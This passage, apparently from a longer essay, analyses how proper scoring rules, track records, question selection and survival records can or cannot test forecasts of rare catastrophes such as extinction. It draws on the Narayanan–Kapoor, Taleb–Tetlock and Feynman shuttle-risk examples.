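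### The log score

Jewson proposes using the likelihood, and its logarithm gives the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.69. The log score is proper, because the expected score

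−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

is lowest when p equals q.

Bickel notes that the log score is the only scoring rule consistent with updating one's trust in forecasters by likelihood ratios. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. For example, Anna's likelihood ratio of 2 over Ben on a rainy day puts her log score ln 2 above his.

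A forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite log score, and no later success can repair the average. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer bet, and argues that the penalty is accurate in such circumstances, though some people think it is too harsh.

The table gives both scores for four forecasters, each of whom assigns one fixed probability to every event in a long series where the true rate is 0.1%.

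| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0010000 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0009998 | 0.0093 |
| 0.1% (the truth) | 0.0009990 | 0.0079 |
| 1% | 0.0010800 | 0.0146 |

The forecaster who states the true probability does best under both scores. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who says 0% does almost as well and beats the one who says 1%, but under the log score, the 0% forecaster does infinitely worse than the others.

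Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, use the same true rate of 0.1%, which they chose to be comparable to the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, shortly before one struck in 2009. They argue that the right score depends on the task. If officials will raise an alarm when the probability passes some threshold, overconfidence may lead to deaths, and the log score may be the better choice.

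The choice of scoring rule matters much less on ordinary questions. Bickel scored five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. The rankings of total scores under the quadratic and log rules had a correlation of 0.991.

### The log score's asymmetry

The log score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently, and the difference depends on whether one looks at a single outcome or the long run. Suppose again that the true rate is 0.1%. Each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who says 1% scores 0.009 lower than one who states the true rate. A forecaster who says 0.01% scores slightly higher than the truthful forecaster on those questions, but ln 10 = 2.3 lower when the event happens.

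In the long run the order reverses. If someone states r times the true rate q, and both numbers are small, the average extra cost per question is approximately

- q(r − 1 − ln r) for the log score, and
- q²(r − 1)² for the Brier score.

The log score's formula gives 6.7q for r = 10 and 1.4q for r = 1/10, so on average it penalises a tenfold overestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. However, the overestimator loses a little on every question where nothing happens, while the underestimator loses a lot, but only when the event happens. Over 400 questions about events with a 0.1% chance, there is a 67% probability that none of the events happens, so the underestimator usually scores better than both the overestimator and someone who states the true probability.

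The average penalty for a given relative error shrinks quickly as events get rarer. If the true rate falls tenfold, the penalty falls tenfold in log score and a hundredfold in Brier score. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, the average penalty for a tenfold overestimate is 0.0000067 in log score and less than a ten-billionth in Brier score.

### Forecasters F and G

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this to argue that a track record cannot show whether someone overestimates tail risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine that forecaster A puts extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. A could have the better record because of slightly better forecasts on everyday questions, yet still overestimate rare risks by orders of magnitude. The essay also argues that extinction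 is too unlike past events for forecasting skill to carry over, but the argument about track records would apply even if skill did carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know every true probability. F always states it, and so does G, except that G forecasts 1% for any event less likely than that, such as one with a true chance of 0.02%. F is the better forecaster by construction, but they say each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better log score, and a trillion for the Brier score.

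A footnote sketches the reasoning, and the steps are easy to fill in. Call the floor ε, so that ε = 0.01.

1. F and G differ only on questions with a true probability q below ε, which is a fraction ε of all the questions.
2. On such a question, G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − q)². Adding this up over all values of q between 0 and ε gives ε³/3, which is G's average shortfall per question over the whole set.
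3. With the log score, G loses about ε − q if the event does not happen and gains ln(ε/q) if it does. The expected shortfall is about (ε − q) − q ln(ε/q). Adding up the first part gives ε²/2 and the second ε²/4, so the average shortfall is ε²/4.
4. With a floor of 1%, the shortfall per question is 0.000025 for the log score and 0.00000033 for the Brier score.
5. Chance moves the scores much more than that. The essay puts the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the chance spread in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N), and N has to be large enough to bring this spread well below the shortfall.
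6. If one ignores the constants and keeps only the powers of ε, N has to be about 1/ε⁴ = 100 million for the log score and 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion for the Brier score.

The constants matter for the log score. A recalculation that is not in the essay goes as follows. The variance of a single score is 0.25 for the log score and 0.039 for the Brier score. Since F and G answer different questions, their luck is independent and the variances add. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the expected shortfall has to be 1.645 times the chance spread. With the log score this gives

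N = 1.645² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

and with the Brier score it gives about 2 trillion. So Narayanan and Kapoor understate the problem for the log score by a factor of about 20, and their figure for the Brier score has the right order of magnitude.

### Giving F and G the same questions

Nearly all of the difficulty comes from assuming that F and G answer different questions. Most of the random variation in their scores comes from the 99% of questions on which they would have given the same forecast. If they answer the same questions, their scores on that 99% are identical whatever happens, so this variation cancels when the scores are compared. This is a paired comparison, and the arithmetic below, like the earlier arithmetic, is not from the essay.

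On shared questions only the difference between the two scores matters. For the log score, the variance of this difference is about ε²/4 per question, the same number as the shortfall. The requirement becomes

N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

For the Brier score, the variance of the difference is about ε⁴/3, and N is about 81,000. Only one question in a hundred here is a tail question. If all of them were, N would fall by another factor of 100.

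| How F and G are compared | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probability below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last two rows are rough because they assume that the total difference follows a normal distribution. Serafini and colleagues warn that this approximation is unreliable when probabilities are close to zero. In 1,080 tail questions with an average chance of 0.5%, only about five events would happen, and a count that small does not follow a normal distribution closely. Using an exact count for the log score, F's chance of winning after 1,080 tail questions is about 93%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,400 tail questions, compared with about 140,000 questions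 of all probabilities.

A tournament could therefore detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks by asking both forecasters the same 1,400 tail questions. That would be a large tournament, but it would need far fewer than a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate when they call such an overestimate "simply empirically undetectable".

Their conclusion still holds for the records that forecasters actually have. The luck cancels completely only because F and G agree on every ordinary question, which real forecasters never do. Suppose instead that on a typical ordinary question one is five percentage points too high and the other five too low, so neither has an advantage there on average. Each outcome still favours one or the other by chance, and with that extra noise it would take more than a hundred billion shared questions to detect G's floor from the Brier score over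 the whole record. Finding the fault would require scoring the tail questions separately.

G's error is also mild. Half of the tail questions have a true probability above 0.5%, and on those G overstates the chance by less than a factor of two. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is nearer to 0.01% makes a much larger error, which takes fewer questions to detect.

### 1% against 0.01%

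Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for many independent events, and one always says 1% while the other always says 0.01%. The first gives each event a 99% chance of not happening and the second gives it 99.99%, so each event that fails to happen multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. If none of the events happen, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 after about 300 questions.

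One event multiplies the odds for the higher forecast by 100, because that forecast gave the event 100 times the probability that the lower one did. If an event happens just after 300 quiet questions, the odds go from 20 to 1 for the lower forecast to 5 to 1 for the higher one. It would then take about 460 more quiet questions to return the odds to 20 to 1 for the lower forecast.

Whichever forecaster is right has a good chance of being vindicated quickly. If the true rate is 0.01%, there is a 97% chance that 300 questions pass without an event. If it is 1%, there is an 80% chance that the first event comes within 161 questions, which would put the odds at 20 to 1 or better in favor of the higher forecast.

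A record of 300 questions without an event is strong evidence against a rate of 1% but weak evidence for 0.01%, because the same record would have a 74% chance of occurring if the true rate were 0.1%. Favoring 0.01% over 0.1% by 20 to 1 takes about 3,300 questions without an event, and favoring one in a million over 0.01% by the same ratio takes about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the higher of the two probabilities. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of A and B, about 300 such questions would be strong evidence against A's repeated estimates of 1% but would barely favor B's estimate of one in a million over one in ten thousand.

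The likelihood ratio can also favour a forecaster who is badly wrong. If the true rate is about 0.2%, the odds between forecasts of 1% and 0.01% don't drift either way, although the first is five times too high and the second twenty times too low. In the long run, the ratio favours the lower forecast if the true rate is below 0.2% and the higher one if it is above.

Serafini and colleagues use a test that allows for both forecasts being wrong. They compare two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 areas, 0.1% and 0.033%, and declare a winner only if the data rule out, with reasonable confidence, every true rate at which the other forecast would score better. With the Brier score, the test favours the higher forecast only if there are more than 12 earthquakes, and the lower one only if there are fewer than 2. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 10 earthquakes are expected,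 and the test is inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% with the log score. If the true rate is 0.033%, it is inconclusive about 85% of the time with either score.

By contrast, a plain likelihood ratio would favour the higher forecast by about 75 to 1 after 10 earthquakes. It separates the forecasts sooner because it only measures which one fits the data better. The stricter test is closer to the situation with extinction, where both groups may be wrong.

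Mistakes in the questions can also decide the result. Serafini and colleagues mention that a few observations can unduly influence likelihood ratios when the probabilities are low. If one question in 300 settles as "yes" by mistake, because of loose wording or a false report, the observed rate is at least 0.33%. The forecaster who says 0.01% will then score worse than the one who says 1%, even if 0.01% was the right probability for every question. A set of tail questions needs an error rate well below the probabilities it is meant to test, which is difficult to achieve at 0.01%.

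The events must also be independent. If 50 of the 300 questions ask about consequences of the same war, they can all resolve "no" because the war did not start, and together they then count for little more than one question. The gap between the two groups in the XPT is smaller in relative terms, at 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100, but each group gave only one estimate for one century. If they had given those numbers for each of many independent events, 58 questions that resolved "no" would put the odds at 20 to 1 for the lower forecast, and one event would multiply the odds for the higher forecast by 6.

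## How does the choice of questions shape a track record?

A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster, much as an exam mark depends on the exam. The people who chose the questions for the US intelligence community's tournaments deliberately left out very unlikely events, so the superforecasters' record contains almost no tail questions to score separately.

### The 10% to 90% rule

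Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that IARPA wanted questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty. Whether the S&P 500 will rise or fall tomorrow is too hard, because almost nobody can get better at predicting it, while whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow is too easy, because almost everybody can predict it correctly. The tournaments therefore used questions about events that expert writers judged in advance to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They asked, for example, whether Assad's regime would collapse in 2013 and how many casualties would result from naval clashes in the South or East China Sea.

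The rule makes sense for a contest meant to find good forecasters. Everyone gives the nuclear war question a probability near zero and gets almost the same score, so the question does not help to rank them. But the rule also removes the kind of question that estimates of extinction risk depend on.

The superforecasters built their reputation on the questions that remained. According to Tetlock and his co-authors, the superforecasters' average Brier scores on more than 400 questions over four years were 25% to 70% lower than those of IARPA's official control group, the competing research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

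The question writers probably misjudged some events, so the record may include a few tail questions. If 20 of the 400 questions were about events that actually had a 1% chance, there would be an 82% chance that none of those events happened. Distinguishing a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.01% takes about 300 such questions.

Forecasters in the tournaments stated many very small probabilities because the scores that Mellers and colleagues describe were averaged over days as well as questions. In January, a forecaster might give Assad a 20% chance of falling by the end of the year, then lower it to 1% on 30 December. The forecaster can get the later number right by noticing how little time is left, which does not help with an event that was very unlikely from the start. Tetlock's long-range study, which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997, also filtered its questions.

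### How a question set changes a score

Suppose Clara answers 100 ordinary questions. She says 30% on 50 of them, and 20 of those events happen. She says 70% on the other 50, and 30 of those happen. Both sets of forecasts are too extreme by ten percentage points, and her Brier score is 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. She then answers 300 more questions about events that nobody expects, saying 1% each time, and none of them happens.

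| | 100 ordinary questions | The same 100 plus 300 sure non-events |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.0026 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.049 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.109 |

Clara's forecasts on the first 100 questions have not changed, but her Brier score is now a quarter of what it was and lower than the superforecasters' 0.086. Her calibration error has also fallen by about three quarters, because each added question contributes only 0.0001. Her resolution, which normally reflects knowledge of the subject, has risen almost fivefold because Murphy's formula counts her separation of the 300 non-events from the ordinary questions, which anyone could have done. If the true chance of each added event was one in a million, her 1% forecasts were ten thousand times too high.

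Choosing one's own questions can have a similar effect. Suppose the true probabilities in a tournament are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, and two forecasters know all of them. One answers every question and has an expected score of 0.197. The other skips every question with a probability between 30% and 70% and has an expected score of 0.157, a fifth lower, although both know the same things.

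Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, point out that the Brier score ignores which questions a person chose to answer. They found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, so a statistical model can estimate ability better if it includes those choices. This is some evidence that the best forecasters don't get ahead by answering only a few safe questions, but they could still be answering many easy ones.

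Question writers can also make a track record look better than it is. In the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, one commenter suggests that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by learning to ask questions that look harder than they are.

The date of a forecast also affects a track record, since a question usually gets easier as its deadline approaches. Tetlock (2015) reported in *Edge Master Class 2015* that superforecasters could assign probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters could 80 days ahead. A regular forecaster who answers a question late can therefore match a superforecaster who answered it much earlier.

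Near-duplicate questions make a track record look longer than it is. The first question on the tournament list published by Moore, Swift and colleagues was whether the six-party talks, between North Korea and five other countries, would formally resume in 2011. Mellers, in *Returns to Precision*, gives another tournament question, which was whether the talks would resume before 1 May 2014. A forecaster who had concluded that North Korea would not rejoin the talks could answer both questions from that one judgment. If a record of 400 questions really consisted of 100 groups of four that always had the same outcome, luck would shift the average score twice as much as it would with 400 independent questions.

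The number of forecasts can be even more misleading. Mellers and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project studied over a million forecasts, but these covered only a little over 500 events. They also report that the project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. A person who always said "no" to tail questions would be right even more often, as with Finley's tornadoes.

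### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

The simplest way to keep the choice of questions from skewing a comparison between forecasters is to give them all the same ones. All the research teams in IARPA's contest forecast the same events, so the Good Judgment Project did not beat its rivals by having an easier set. But the comparison is fair only for the kinds of question in the set. If none of them are about rare catastrophes, the comparison can't show who judges those better.

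Forecasters who answer different questions can instead receive relative scores. The simplest relative score is a forecaster's score minus the average score of everyone who answered the same question. Metaculus says it measures each forecaster's relative skill over many questions. A commenter in the forum discussion notes that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, rewards both relative and ordinary Brier scores.

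Scoring Clara relative to other forecasters on the same questions would remove most of the benefit of her padding. If the others scored 0.20 on the 100 ordinary questions, where she scored 0.25, and said 1% on the other 300, as she did, she would be 0.05 worse than average on the first group and average on the second. Over all 400 questions she would be only 0.0125 worse, so padding can still hide a weakness, though it can't make her look better than average. Relative scores also depend on who else answered, since a weak crowd is easier to beat. On tail questions, relative Brier scores are as insensitive to large errors as ordinary Brier scores are.

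The third remedy is to adjust scores for question difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes methods for this, from z-scores to item response models. A z-score divides a relative score by the spread of everyone's scores on that question, so each question counts about equally.

Standardizing Brier scores within each question can make matters worse for tail questions. Suppose two people answer 1,000 questions about events that each have a 0.1% chance. One always says 0.1%, which is correct, and the other always says 0%. With only two people, standardizing turns the better score on each question into −1 and the worse one into +1, however small the difference. The person who says 0% gets the better score on about 999 questions and looks far more accurate than the person who gave the correct probability. The ordinary Brier score would have ranked them correctly on average.

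Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together, from the pattern of who did well on which questions. Rare events provide little information for these estimates. If an event does not happen and everyone gave it a low probability, everyone scores well, and the model will rate the question as easy whether the true chance was 1% or one in a million.

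Even a well-adjusted track record is most informative about questions like those it contains. AI Impacts reviewed the Good Judgment Project's evidence and put past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the factors associated with successful forecasting.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has a more basic objection. He argues that a yes-or-no question is often the wrong one to ask because it leaves out how bad the event would be. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguished yes-or-no bets from exposures whose losses depend on the size of the event. They warned that using these bets to insure against those exposures can be disastrous.

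*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) illustrates this difference with a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall. The market will probably rise, but a bet on a fall earns 1.1% on average. The trader's forecast and bet are both sensible, but someone who judged him only by how often his bets won would think he was a bad trader.

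The same applies to disasters. Let K be a threshold, such as 10 million deaths in a pandemic, and let P(x) be the probability that the loss exceeds x. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events above the threshold as

expected loss = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K upwards

The first term counts every event above the threshold as a loss of exactly K, and the second adds the losses beyond K. If a pandemic kills K + 3 people, the first term counts K of the deaths and the second counts the other three, because the toll exceeded K, K + 1 and K + 2. A forecast of P(K) is enough to calculate the first term but not the second.

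The size of the second term depends on how quickly larger losses become rarer. With a thin tail, such as that of human heights, the second term hardly matters at high thresholds, because people taller than 2.2 metres are rarely much taller. With a fat tail, an event that passes the threshold may far exceed it. Statisticians describe a fat tail by a parameter α, where doubling the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 2 to the power α. Taleb shows that the true expected loss is then α/(α − 1) times the first term, if α is greater than 1.

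Suppose that a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing more than 10 million people. The first term is 100,000 expected deaths, and the total depends on α:

| Tail parameter α | Chance of exceeding twice the toll, relative to the chance of exceeding the toll | Expected deaths from pandemics above 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 150,000 |
| 1.5 | about 1/3 | 300,000 |
| 1.15 | a little under 1/2 | 770,000 |
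| 1 | 1/2 | infinite |

Two forecasters who both say 1% get the same Brier score in all four cases. Taleb's group estimates that α is below 1 for both pandemics and wars. The number of deaths can't be infinite, because the world has only about 8 billion people. With that ceiling, the expected number of deaths is about 770,000 for an α of 1 and 5.6 million for an α of 0.5. Taleb argues that when the ceiling is this remote, it is practical to treat the loss as if it had no ceiling.

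Fat tails also make it hard to learn the average loss from past data. In a subsection of *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo repeats Taleb's rule of thumb that variables with a tail exponent (α) of 2.5 or less are unpredictable in practice, because their averages take too many observations to stabilize. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo calculate in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that with an α of about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to get the same gain in reliability as 30 observations from a normal distribution.

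That paper concerned forecasts of COVID-19, but it also called superforecasting a "masquerade" and said that using sports-like tournaments to assess tails "violates elementary probability theory". Yet it concedes that the Brier score suits yes-or-no events, and that the probability of passing a threshold can be quite easy to estimate even when the average loss is impossible to estimate. But a probability estimated from past events does not extend reliably to events larger than any in the data.

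### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in the same journal that their tournaments were never meant to assess tails, and that IARPA needed questions that would settle soon enough to give forecasters feedback. They compared Taleb's dismissal to rejecting a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

They also noted that in *The Black Swan* Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which also used Brier scores, for showing that political experts were poorly calibrated. They asked why later tournaments could not also show that some people are well calibrated. But poor calibration on ordinary events gives some reason to doubt a person's judgment of rarer ones, while good calibration shows only that the person can judge ordinary events.

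The strongest argument from Tetlock and his co-authors is that precaution also needs probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors had admitted that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limited their case for precaution to systemic risks that spread by multiplying, as a contagious disease does. Tetlock and his co-authors replied that people can invent a worst-case story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Unless someone judges how likely each story is, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto a technology. Tetlock had similarly argued in 2015 that people have to set priorities because nobody can prepare for everything, and that they need probabilities to do so.

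To show how accuracy and caution fit together, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell real threats from false ones from how readily that person raises an alarm. Their figures are rough approximations based on tournament results:

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
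| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The superforecasters' advantage is large when it is acceptable to miss half of the threats, but small when almost none may be missed, as most people would want for extinction. The figures also assume events with chances of 10% to 90%. If the same skill somehow carried over to 10,000 possible threats, of which ten were real, superforecasters would raise about 1,600 false alarms to catch five of them, and regular forecasters would raise about 3,100. That would be a real improvement, but nearly every alarm would still be false.

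Tetlock and his co-authors wrote that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the power of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". They added that nobody had tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters could produce teams able to handle tail risks, and that neither they nor their critics knew at what point their methods would stop improving forecasts. They also agreed that tail risks call for other methods, such as asking forecasters for a whole distribution of outcomes and using the log score.

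### What the dispute settles

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and his co-authors said that skill at predicting the probability of passing a threshold gives "no information" about the expected loss. Their formula contradicts this, because its first term includes that probability, P(K). If the shape of the tail stays the same, doubling P(K) doubles every finite figure in the table of expected deaths. Their better argument is that the shape may change. A change that makes extreme losses larger can raise the expected loss while lowering P(K), so P(K) alone can be misleading.

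They also pointed out that a word such as "war" does not define an event under fat tails, since a war may cause 200 casualties or a million. A precise threshold defines the event, but the size of the loss remains hard to estimate. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, a forecaster whose probability is wrong by a factor of ten will be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the size of loss that is exceeded with that probability.

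Finally, they asked whether raising the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. The question is fair, but the change in its example is small. Tetlock and his co-authors had asked what a US president would have done differently in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A better estimate could plausibly have changed policy in that case.

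Each side also demanded the other's track record. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to be open about how his investment strategies had performed. He replied that a single record can't support a general claim, then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich.

Tetlock and Taleb disagree even about their joint 2013 paper. Tetlock says it presented the two approaches as complementary, and Taleb says it argued the opposite. The abstract fits Taleb's reading better, because it stresses the dangers of confusing the two kinds of exposure and mentions no benefit from combining them. Tetlock said in 2015 that the paper had probably failed to reconcile them.

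Taleb's point about severity matters most for questions with a wide range of possible losses. In the XPT's question on catastrophe, for example, the real death toll could be up to ten times the 10% threshold. The extinction threshold is already close to the maximum, so the number of people killed is almost the same however extinction happens. A reliable probability of extinction would therefore be very informative, and Taleb's formula gives no reason to dismiss it. But such a probability is hard to get, because a tournament of events with chances of 10% to 90% does not test the ability to estimate it, and the people who ran the tournaments agree.

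## What can survival so far tell us about extinction estimates?

Humanity's survival so far is some evidence that extinction is unlikely, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many separate times extinction could have happened. A forecast for 2100 can be tested only once, so its outcome will be weak evidence about whose estimate was right.

If people are still alive in 2100, the superforecasters' 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the domain experts' 6% will have given it 94%. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 in the superforecasters' favour. Someone who now thinks it equally likely that 1% or 6% is the right number should, in 2100, be 51.3% confident in 1%. The XPT's other long-range forecasts are not much more informative:

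| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | If it does not happen, ratio for the superforecasters | If it happens, ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 1.05 | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 1.14 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 1.11 | 5.6 |

Survival so far does little to show which extinction estimate is right, even when the estimates differ enormously. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10. Surviving those five years would shift the odds between the two extremes by a factor of only 1.11, toward the lower estimate.

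If extinction happens, nobody will be there to score the forecasts or collect a bet. So the only outcome that can be scored favours the lower estimate, even if the higher one was right. This also gives forecasters a bad incentive, even under a proper scoring rule. Because forecasts are scored only if extinction does not happen, a forecaster who states a probability p always gets a Brier score of p², and does best by stating 0% whatever she believes. The log score has the same flaw. Questions about catastrophes short of extinction avoid it, because most people could survive one, but a single outcome would still be weak evidence.

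### The rule of three

If an event has the same chance p in each of N independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in N trials, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can exclude, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about 3%. The rule needs more than 30 trials, and for shorter records the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), where N is the number of trials.

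Applied to centuries without extinction, the exact formula gives these bounds:

| Centuries without extinction | Highest risk per century compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

The last line is roughly the record of *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old. Its bound of 0.15% applies only to natural hazards, because the rule assumes that the risk is the same in every century, and for nearly all of those centuries there were no nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI systems. Both groups in the XPT put the risk from natural hazards at 0.004%, well below the bound. Their overall estimates of 1% and 6% are far above it, but those include the newer hazards, so the record doesn't refute them.

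The record for nuclear weapons begins in 1945, and 81 years of data are too few for the rule to exclude a risk of 97% per century.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a Bayesian objection to the rule. When an event has never happened, the estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs, and the priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance can disagree. After one century without extinction, a prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 33% per century, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 25%. After 2,000 centuries, the estimates are 0.05% and 0.025%, which differ by a factor of two but are both small.

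The paper also warns that using the upper bound to be cautious may cause errors in later calculations. Suppose an analyst lists ten natural hazards, gives each the bound of 0.15% per century, and adds them to get 1.5%. No hazard of any kind has wiped out humanity in those 2,000 centuries, so the bound for all ten together is still 0.15%, and the analyst's total is ten times too high.

### Years and countries that share a hazard

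Counting the nuclear record in years instead of centuries does not add evidence, even though it gives more trials. Eighty-one years without extinction give an upper bound of 3.6% per year. Over a century, that amounts to a risk of about 97%, which is the same bound we get by counting in centuries.

Counting each country separately is worse, because it gives a wrong bound. About 190 countries over 81 years make some 15,000 country-years without extinction, for which the rule of three gives a bound of 0.02%. But a disaster capable of ending humanity would strike all the countries together. If one survives a given year, the others almost certainly do too, so the year provides one result rather than 190. Even if the correlation between countries were only 0.5, all 190 would provide about as much information about the average rate as two independent countries.

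The risk in different years can also depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose that a laboratory technique either can or cannot create a pathogen that would kill everyone, and that nobody has tried it yet. There is no risk from the technique before the first attempt in either case, so surviving a thousand such years would not be evidence for either possibility. The same applies to any danger that depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet, which is the kind that most concerned the XPT's experts.

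### The Space Shuttle

When trials repeat, they can quickly settle a dispute over small probabilities. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, gives a range from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

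Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012) lists 135 flights by the end of the programme in 2011 and two losses, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The odds between the two estimates moved as follows:

1. Each safe flight favoured the managers by 0.99999/0.99, or about 1.01. After 24 safe flights the odds were 1.27 to 1 in their favour.
2. The loss on flight 25 was 1,000 times likelier under the engineers' figure, which put the odds at about 790 to 1 for the engineers.
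3. By the end of the programme, 133 safe flights favoured the managers by a factor of 3.8 and two losses favoured the engineers by a factor of a million. The odds were about 263,000 to 1 for the engineers.

These figures use the exact sequence of safe flights and losses. Asking only whether at least one of the first 25 flights was lost gives about 890 to 1, because that question ignores when the loss occurred.

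Neither the agency nor the engineers had a single estimate of the risk. A NASA official told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that before Challenger the agency put it at 1 in 10,000. The flight record would have favored the engineers' estimate over that one by 79 to 1 after Challenger and by about 2,700 to 1 by the end of the program, which is still decisive. When Feynman asked about the shuttle's main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300.

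The risk also varied between shuttle flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned over 30 years to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix. By the end it had fallen almost tenfold. But according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, the risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank and more debris began to strike the orbiter.

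Hamlin's recalculated risk for the first flight was about 1 in 12, so the engineers' 1 in 100 was much too low for the early flights. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss would have been 12%. Applying the rule of three just before the Challenger launch would not have revealed the danger either, because 24 safe flights are compatible with any risk up to about 1 in 8.5. If the managers had been right, confirming their figure by the same rule would have taken 300,000 safe flights.

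Benjamin et al. also mention an early analysis that predicted a loss on 1 flight in 35. The full record of 135 flights favours a rate of 1 in 100 over that prediction by only 1.5 to 1.

Feynman thought NASA had better evidence than its count of safe flights. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, which were not designed to erode. Because those flights returned safely, officials considered the erosion acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He argued that if the risk of failure is not tiny, near failures on ordinary flights will reveal it long before there are enough losses to calculate a rate.

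### The anthropic shadow

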